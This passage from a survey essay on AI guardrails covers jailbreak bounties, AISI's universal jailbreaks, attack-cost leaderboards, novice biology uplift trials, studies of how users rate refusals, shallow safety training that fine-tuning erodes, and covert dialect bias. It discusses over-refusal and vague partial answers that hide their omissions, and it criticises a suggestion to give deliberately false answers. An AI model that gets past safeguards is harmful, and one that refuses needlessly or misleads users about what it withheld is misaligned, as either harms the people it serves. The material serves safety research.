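| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is the best supported of these results. The final version uses about 1/29 as much computation as the 2025 design and shows no sign of being weaker.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and contrasts it with the 0.38% in the original paper. Most of that drop doesn't come from the three changes, because the rebuilt 2025 design already refused only 0.073% of requests. The last change raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. One request in 2,000 is still very few, even if most of those flags fall on harmless users because harmful requests are so rare.

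The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because it rests on 13 vulnerabilities in the other system and one in the final version. If the two were equally vulnerable and those 14 had fallen at random across all the attempts, the final version would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the bounties and half of the questions along the way, and the systems protected different Claude models.

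Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Participants had also failed to get the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with "substantial effort and automated tools". The programme's result therefore depended on who took part as well as on the filter. Those experts might also do better than the participants against the final version.

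### Attacks that make the model worse

An attacker who gets past a filter doesn't necessarily get a good answer. To avoid detection, attackers often have to make the model work in an awkward way, which leads to more mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two successful kinds of attack to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the second attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing.

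These filters are mainly meant to stop novices, who can't tell a correct step from a wrong one. Errors also accumulate over a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, in line with the best participant's six out of ten. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps would be 0.6%. They stress that this is only an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere.

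Some attacks barely weaken the model. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, in which a model reproduces known software flaws. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under attack and 83.6% without it, practically the same share. With the safeguards on, the attacked model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI had improved them. The protection in this test therefore came entirely from the blocking. Cunningham and colleagues had expected that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less, based on the gap between 49% and 32.3%.

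### A jailbreak in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had far more success than Anthropic's bounty hunters. AISI is a government body with about 100 employees, and it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and that the answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

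The effort had risen steeply, however. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack against the biology safeguards of one leading model. Breaking the safeguards of another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

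Two models are limited evidence for this conclusion. AISI doesn't name them, and if they came from different companies, part of the difference may be due to the companies rather than the generations. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives other times that vary almost as much. Against a single model, his team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies calls the time to a successful attack "a pretty rough metric".

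AISI attributes these differences to the work that companies put into their defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted. The institute also suggests that a subject is easier to defend if it has few harmless uses, because a company can then block requests broadly without refusing many harmless ones.

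Most of the newer results come from cybersecurity, which has many harmless uses. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the changes worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

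AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block these attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In February 2026, AISI also reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

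The 2025 figure of "7 hours" is for biology and the 2026 figure of "six hours" is for cybersecurity, so together they don't show that guardrails had stopped improving. Davies's team had needed only minutes for most subjects other than biology, so six hours could be a considerable advance.

OpenAI has since put more work into training GPT-6 Astra itself. When it released the model, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows progress against the attacks in OpenAI's collection, but the tests don't measure how long an expert would need to find an attack outside it.

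### What an hour of effort measures

AISI's seven hours is the time experts took to succeed, while Anthropic's 1,736 hours is the total time spent by everyone who took part, successful or not, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the 2025 test of the prototype, 183 people spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. Attackers later broke the rebuilt 2025 design with attacks that got answers to all eight questions, which they reported took 27 hours on average. The average participant in the first test may therefore have stopped at about the point where success starts to become likely, and many such short attempts don't substitute for one person working on the problem for months.

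The total also depends on whom the organisers count. Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours for the public challenge covers the 339 people who passed at least one question. Counting all 13,960 users who tried it gives more than 10,000 hours for the same week and filter.

The number of attempts is no more reliable as a measure of effort. Attackers made 198,000 attempts against the final version of the classifiers in 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. When attackers send many slight variations of one idea, they find fewer vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, even if the filter is no better.

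Testers also get help that criminals don't. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would need longer, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did to find a biology attack. But these figures measure the effort of discovering an attack. Reusing a published one took only minutes with the first of AISI's two models.

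### When the search finds nothing

A simple calculation shows how much a failed search can rule out. Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that they find none in T hours is:

P(none) = e^(−λT)

This probability falls below 5% only when λ is greater than about 3/T. With T = 1,736 hours, the result is strong evidence against any rate above about one jailbreak per 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half. The failed search is therefore compatible with a filter that a small, determined team could break within a month, even if the team were no more skilled than the average participant.

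*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how AI agents assist with illicit tasks, borrows a better way to report such results from medical statistics. Survival analysis deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death, including for patients who are still alive when the study ends. If S is the number of strategies an attacker tries up to and including the first that works, the survival curve is:

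Sur(s) = Pr(S > s)

The curve gives the probability that the guardrail is still unbroken after s strategies. A tester who stops after 50 strategies has no data beyond that point. The curve can also show that attackers break one model much sooner than another, even if they eventually break both equally often.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested several companies' models in July. It tried 1,000 random combinations of largely public techniques on each model, and another 500 that experts had put together. It called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. The random search found 63 universal combinations for Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. With expert guidance, it found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini.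 Grok 4.5 had refused nearly all the dangerous requests in SpaceXAI's radiological and nuclear test, so a model can have a high refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts and still be jailbroken very cheaply.

The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and they give only a minimum cost for these models. This is the right way to report it, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them might work.

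They also found none for GPT-5.5, the model that AISI had broken in six hours. OpenAI had changed the safeguards between the two tests, which may partly explain the difference. But Timm and colleagues also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and they describe their test as a minimum standard that doesn't guarantee security. AISI's success against GPT-5.6 Sol in every round shows more directly that a model with a clean result on the leaderboard can still be broken.

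The same results suggest that how much effort an attacker needs depends on the weakest guardrail available. Timm and colleagues point out that a terrorist who fails with one model can try another, and if both can provide the answer, the hours it takes to break the better-guarded one hardly matter. Those hours matter most for abilities that only the newest models have. AISI argues that strong safeguards on those models create an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can fix software or prepare for an attack before the same ability becomes cheap and widespread. In late 2025 it estimated that openly available models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that range, since its weights came out about five months after the Anthropic model it matched in AISI's hacking tests.

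## Studies with people: what safeguards stop and how refusals are received

When an expert breaks a guardrail in seven hours, the answer does harm only if somebody can act on it. Researchers measure how much models help by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet. They call the difference in what the groups achieve uplift. A guardrail against misuse is useful to the extent that it reduces uplift for people with bad intentions. Other people get refusals too, and separate studies measure how they react.

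### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They could use models for one task and only ordinary web search for the next. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, with or without models.

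Participants with access to models could use several, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could compare the models' answers. They could also use Claude Opus 4 after its release halfway through the study. The eight task sets covered subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments, handling human pathogens and programming laboratory robots. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

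Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without, but still wrong more than four times out of five. The researchers describe them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% is odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%.

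Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. But the comparison is uneven, because novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and experts had only 15 to 30.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, and many participants would have done better by copying the models' answers. On a test of molecular biology, a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult models scored 25.3%.

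### What the 89.6% counts

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of models in biology. Their main evidence is that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty overcoming safeguards. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards.

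Few of them can have reported this, because they weren't asked about it. Participants wrote free-form notes after each task, and a language model searched the notes for complaints about safety filters or refusals. The instructions didn't mention safeguards, although they did ask where participants had got stuck and when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, which might have prompted some complaints. The 89.6% therefore includes anyone who never triggered a guardrail and anyone who met a refusal but didn't write about it.

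The published figures for participants with models can't all be fractions of 57 or any smaller number. They all fit fractions of 77, which would make the 89.6% equal to 69 out of 77. The analysis probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each task set.

A separate measure in the same analysis flagged refusals by a model in the notes of 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without. The second group had no model that could refuse them, so at least some of what the measure flagged must have been something else. The measure therefore can't show how often participants met a refusal.

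Zhang and colleagues name the models in their experiment but not the safeguards around them. Participants used the models through a tool built for the study, so filters in the companies' own apps may not have applied. Some guardrails were evidently active in at least part of the work, because two of the four models that the researchers tested on the Long-Form Virology task set without a human refused most or all of the prompts.

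*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, argues that this was the only task set likely to trigger safeguards, so it is unsurprising that safeguards caused little difficulty on the others. Its writer drafted the post with the help of chatbots, which makes it a weak authority, but the objection is sound. A filter meant to stop weapons work should let a novice get help with exam questions about laboratory technique. The critic may go too far in calling the other tasks benign, since one set deals with isolating and growing human pathogens. Still, providers might reasonably have decided in 2025 to allow such questions.

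Long-Form Virology was also the only task set on which models didn't help. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result doesn't show whether guardrails prevented uplift or made no difference. Only about 15 people attempted the task set, and the researchers had given all of them the key scientific paper, which reduced the need for a model. One participant's notes also describe a model helping quickly with drafting and formatting on this task set.

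Scale AI states the finding more cautiously in its own summary, writing that refusals "did not appear to meaningfully limit access" to most of the relevant information. That is fair for these tasks and models. But nobody asked the participants to seek help with building a weapon, so the finding doesn't show that they could have got it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but false answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because users can recognise a refusal and look for another route. The study did not give any group deliberately false answers, so this suggestion is untested. Giving false answers would also make false positives much more harmful, because a toxicologist who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal may use a convincing falsehood.

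### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti's post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Righetti then helped test whether such models let untrained people do the hands-on work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to work out the methods for themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing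 a harmless virus. Together these tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The models came from the same three companies and mostly the same generation as those in the other study, with GPT-5 added in the fifth week.

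Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

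The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on completion. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does count against a very large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as they did the odds of a correct answer in the computer study, about 17 of the 77 would have finished.

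Safety classifiers were off throughout. The models presumably kept the refusals they had learned in training, but questions about ordinary human cells and a harmless virus should rarely trigger them. The low completion rate therefore shows how little the models helped these novices finish even when safeguards hardly interfered, and it is not evidence that guardrails worked.

### Why both studies can be right

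| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and coding at a computer | Eight weeks in a laboratory |
| Success without models | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the main tasks |
| Success with models | Just over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed the main tasks |
| Guardrails | Not specified, but some models refused some prompts | Classifiers off |

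A model can fully answer a written question, but in a laboratory someone still has to keep cells free of contamination, notice when they look unhealthy and repeat failed steps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos can show techniques that are hard to put into words.

Errors also do more damage in the laboratory than on a test, because a wrong piece of DNA can make weeks of work useless. Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. An expert might have noticed the mistakes.

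*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the two studies, calls both of them randomised trials. That is only partly true of the computer study, because the ten people who did the written tasks switched between conditions in a fixed order. The difference between the two studies' tasks matters more, since even a perfectly randomised version of the computer study would measure how well people answer questions.

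Neither study establishes an upper limit on what models can do now. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors, novices' ability to get help from models will probably change, and the trial didn't test models with extra tools. It also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate effects in the real world.

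### The comparison that would isolate a guardrail

To measure what a guardrail prevents, researchers need to give some people a model with the guardrail and others the same model without it. Let s₀ be the success rate of people with only the internet, s₁ the rate with the guarded model and s₂ the rate with the unguarded one. The share of uplift that the guardrail prevents is:

(s₂ − s₁) / (s₂ − s₀)

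Suppose that 10% of people succeed with the internet (s₀), 12% with the guarded model (s₁) and 20% with the unguarded one (s₂). The guardrail then removes eight of the ten points of uplift, or 80%. Zhang and colleagues measured s₀ and something like s₁, for an unknown mixture of guardrails. Hong and colleagues measured s₀ and something close to s₂. Combining their results wouldn't work, because participants answered questions in one study and grew cells in the other.

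Judging by the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest uplift on this kind of laboratory work, which weakens the case for classifiers that block large numbers of harmless biology questions in order to stop novices. The case could still be strong for newer models, or for people with training, for whom missing information may be the main obstacle. Anthropic's own trials with Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

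A direct test of a guardrail would be hard to run. The tasks would have to look dangerous enough to trigger it, but be safe for novices and easy enough for a fair number of them to complete. Researchers would need about 430 people in each of the two groups with models, more than five times as many as in the laboratory trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a guardrail cut completion from 10% to 5%. A study of planning or troubleshooting at a computer could be much cheaper, but it would leave out the manual work on which most of the novices failed.

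### How people rate different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific, to rate a chatbot's answers to questions that could be innocent or harmful. Each participant rated eight answers, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

The wording of a question stayed the same while the motive changed. For example, one participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, and another as someone who wanted to offend people with them. GPT-4o had written five kinds of answer in advance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, a vague partial answer and a full answer. After each answer, participants rated their satisfaction, frustration and several other reactions on seven-point scales.

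Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they had been assigned. Partial answers were clearly the best of the other four types of response. Compared with full answers, they lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with reasons and offers of related information ranked between partial answers and flat refusals. The assigned motive made almost no difference by itself.

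The partial answers in the experiment differed from OpenAI's safe completions, so the finding may not apply to them. Zheng and colleagues defined partial answers as deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing, and say that they create "an illusion of compliance". That makes them closer to hidden weakening, a form of over-restriction. GPT-5, by contrast, declined to give figures for the firework question, referred the user to other sources and offered a different kind of help.

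Participants rated these answers as more transparent than flat refusals, even though the answers concealed their omissions. They gave their ratings straight after reading and did not need the information, so they had little chance to discover that it was inadequate. A chemist who had tried to follow a vague protocol would probably rate it differently.

In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, which is another reason for caution about satisfaction ratings. Adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people who received such refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received none. The study applies mainly to systems that don't know an answer, where refusing is plainly better than making one up. A company that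 trained a model to maximise satisfaction could end up rewarding made-up answers.

Zheng and colleagues found that models of early 2025 seldom gave partial answers, and that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest. Training would therefore have discouraged partial answers, the kind of refusal that people disliked least. OpenAI's reward for safe completions, which it used for GPT-5 a few months later, encourages them.

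Participants in the experiment acted out motives the researchers had assigned, and nobody could check how seriously they took the part. People playing a malicious user reacted worse to a refusal than people playing an innocent one, but that is weak evidence about real attackers. Participants also saw each answer in isolation, whereas a real user can explain the purpose and ask again.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena votes

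Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website ask their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models and vote on which is better. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, where the stated reason is safety or norms, from technical ones, where it is a lack of some ability or data.

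In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) reports that ethical refusals won only 8% of comparisons, while answers normally won 36%. The normal rate is presumably below half because many comparisons ended in ties. Part of the gap comes from the setting, since voters see a refusal beside another model's answer, which may be exactly what they asked for. Users of an ordinary chatbot have no other answer to compare the refusal with.

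The analysis also didn't adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered. Some voters surely wanted something harmful or were testing what they could get. A person who asks for help with a crime may well vote against a model that correctly refuses, but that vote isn't a sign of over-refusal. To estimate how much refusals hurt users with harmless requests, a researcher would have to separate those users' votes from the rest.

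Votes like these can still influence how companies train models, since a high place in a public ranking is good publicity. A company that competes for votes therefore has a reason to refuse less, whether or not the requests are safe. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use data from the same site to model how refusal policies affect a company's market share and whether people make risky requests.

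A company that relies on AI graders may get the opposite signal. A follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. It found no such gap for technical refusals. OpenAI used AI graders to measure the helpfulness of safe completions, and many researchers use them in over-refusal tests. Graders with this bias would make a cautious model look more helpful than its users find it.

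### Do people leave after a refusal?

Kireyev measured what people do after a refusal rather than what they prefer. An ordinary experiment would require a company to answer some risky prompts on purpose, which raises ethical problems. He instead used stored conversations, which come close to a natural experiment because randomness can lead the same model to refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another.

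For each conversation, let T be 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal and 0 if it wasn't. Let Y(1) be 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, and Y(0) be 1 if the same user would send one after an answer. Each is 0 otherwise. The effect of a refusal on the people who got one is:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

E means the average. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one conversation, so Kireyev estimates the missing one from conversations with very similar prompts and similar risk scores. The estimate is right only if the conversations being compared don't differ systematically in anything else that affects the user's next step. For instance, a user who writes in the style of a jailbreak may be more likely both to get a refusal and to try again.

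Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, using only prompts that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. He got 13 estimates that were precise enough to use, some for the same model in different collections. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and the estimate for the much newer GPT-4.1 mini was close to zero.

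Refusals may have become less off-putting between the old and new models, but the difference could also come from the people who used each model. Kireyev attributes one apparent increase in continued use, for GPT-3.5, to persistent users who kept retrying the request. A further message can therefore signal frustration, and a user who leaves may have got what they needed. The method measures whether a refusal ends a conversation, which matters to a company that wants to keep its customers, but not what the user lost because of the refusal.

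### Professionals whose work a guardrail blocks

These studies hardly include the people with the most to lose from a wrongful block. Zheng and colleagues recruited members of the public, and the votes and conversations came from anyone who used a free website. Ratings of a chatbot's reply about jokes can't be used to measure how much a refusal would set back a vaccine researcher or a hospital pharmacist. Models' refusals of defensive requests in a cybersecurity competition and Patrick Boyle's account of daily frustration in bioengineering are more relevant to such work, but neither gives the share of professionals affected or the time they lose.

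A survey could provide those numbers if it recruited people regardless of their experience with refusals. If a guardrail interrupted 10% of biologists every week, and those biologists were five times as likely as the others to answer a survey about blocked work, about 36% of the replies would report weekly interruptions. The survey would also need to record what people did next, because rewording a question takes a minute, but applying for trusted access or abandoning an experiment may set work back by weeks.

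## Before-and-after tests: behaviours that guardrails remove, hide or leave

A refusal doesn't show whether a model is able to help. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved most of the CyberGym security tasks without its guardrails and none with them, so the guardrails had suppressed the ability without removing it. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data comes much closer to removing the ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models didn't match an unfiltered one even after long further training.

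A suppressed ability can return if someone gets past the guardrail or later training disturbs it. To find out whether a restriction has removed an ability or only suppressed it, researchers compare the model before and after the restriction, then change something else, such as the wording of the test, and check whether the old behaviour returns.

Bias, flattery and deception are harder to classify because they are tendencies rather than abilities. A novelist may want a model to write a flattering courtier's lines, and a teacher may want it to explain a racist stereotype. Developers therefore want to keep the ability but stop the model from flattering or stereotyping people when no one has asked it to, including in situations nobody thought to test. The best evidence that training has achieved this is a low rate of the behaviour in tests that don't resemble the training.

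### The first few words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They used small versions of two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, because they considered these models' safety training closest to that of leading proprietary models. Both models also come in a base version without safety training.

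Given 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the base version of Gemma 85.4%. For the safety-trained versions, the rates were 0% and 2.1%. The researchers then made the base models start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Their rates of harmful answers fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to the safety-trained rates. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology like this.

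The safety-trained models seem to rely on the same effect. Llama opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

To check this more precisely, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models one token at a time. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities, P, differ from the base model's, Q:

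D = Σ P(w) × log[P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w. If the two models make identical predictions, D is zero. The researchers calculated D at successive positions in a collection of harmful answers and found that it was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had changed how these models begin an answer to a harmful request much more than how they would continue one.

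Such a shallow change can look like a complete success. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and finishes 90% of those it starts. It then gives a full harmful answer 63% of the time. If training cuts the first figure to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, the rate of full harmful answers falls to 0.9%.

Qi and colleagues also explain why training tends to stop there. People don't write example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the model never learns to refuse after a harmful beginning. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning that training could penalise.

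Llama's suppression of harmful answers was fragile even when nobody was trying to break it. Further training on dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, and training on database queries raised it to 15.4%. Neither set of examples teaches anything about crime, so the model must already have been able to give harmful answers. Gemma barely changed, with rates of 2.0% and 2.8%, so this side effect isn't inevitable.

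The result matters to companies that let customers train their own copy of a proprietary model. When the researchers penalised changes to the model's first five tokens during this training, Llama's rate rose only to 3.2% in both cases. It learned the two tasks nearly as well as it had without the penalty, but in a third experiment, on school mathematics, its accuracy after training was 37.4% with the penalty and 41.7% without it.

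### Training a model to stop partway

Qi and colleagues propose fixing this by training the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the training example began with the refusal. Otherwise, 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came first. The resulting text makes little sense, but it gives the model practice in stopping at any point. They also included everyday instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

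The repaired Llama differed from the base model much further into a harmful answer. In eight tests covering three kinds of attack, success rates fell from between 36.5% and 84.3% to between 1.0% and 19.0%. The model also remained useful for everyday instructions. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. However, everyday instructions rarely mention poisons or explosives, so this comparison could easily miss a rise in over-refusal on borderline questions. The repaired model also still had the ability to give harmful answers, and it remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

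Later work has deepened guardrails in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of safety training with a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. In all three models tested, total suppression over the first 128 tokens was about three times as large with staged training. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with the standard method. The 200 answers came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

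*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models recognise harm better than their shallow refusals imply. Its researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the model's turn into harmful and harmless answers, and examined the model's internal activity at that marker. The later they placed it, the more easily they could tell the two kinds of answer apart. The signal was much less clear at the last token of the answer itself. The model apparently has the information it needs to stop halfway through a harmful answer, but ordinary refusal training doesn't teach it to use it. This also helps to explain why classifiers that read a model's activations work well for providers.

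Llama 2 dates from 2023, and companies have since changed their methods. A safe completion requires the model to leave out particular details throughout an answer, so a stock opening isn't enough to produce one. GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's, which would be surprising if its safety training affected only the first few words. Safety training in the newest proprietary models is therefore probably less shallow than in Llama 2, though outsiders can't check this without the versions from before that training.

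### Racial bias without any mention of race

Developers have trained models against open prejudice for years, and a company can check the result by asking a model what it thinks of a group. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, designed a test that never mentions the group. They gave models texts in African American English and standard American English, and compared the models' predictions about the writers. In African American English, for example, "he be working late" means that he usually works late. The sentence may suggest something about the speaker's background, but it contains no slur or statement about race.

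The models associated speakers of African American English with worse character traits. They also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them or sentenced them to death more often.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. This feedback consists of people's ratings of answers, which determine what the model learns to write. GPT-3.5's stereotypes about African Americans were weaker and much more positive than GPT-3's when the researchers named the group explicitly, but no more favourable when dialect was the only clue.

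The data fit the explanation that training improved the overt stereotypes and left the covert ones unchanged. This is simpler than the interpretation, sometimes given, that training turned overt prejudice into covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers filtered openly racist text and trained against openly racist answers, but had no measures aimed at covert prejudice. Human feedback may not explain the whole change, because GPT-3.5 was a later model that differed from GPT-3 in other ways too, unlike the controlled pairs OpenAI trained to study safe completions.

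Covert bias may matter more for people affected by a model's decisions. An employer who uses a model to sort job applications will rarely ask it about African Americans, but the model will process plenty of text in which applicants' language reflects their backgrounds. A filter for hateful content has nothing to flag in that text. The gap between what the model writes about a group and how it treats the group's members can therefore persist while every standard safety score improves.

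Guardrails may contribute to the gap. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research finding that filters that clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models also tend to rate text in the dialect lower. If so, filters meant to keep offensive text out of a model also leave it with fewer ordinary examples of the dialect.

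### Stereotyped word associations

Direct questions can also miss forms of prejudice other than dialect bias. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai et al., 2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with words such as "good" and "bad". People who sincerely reject a stereotype may still be quicker to make the stereotyped pairing.

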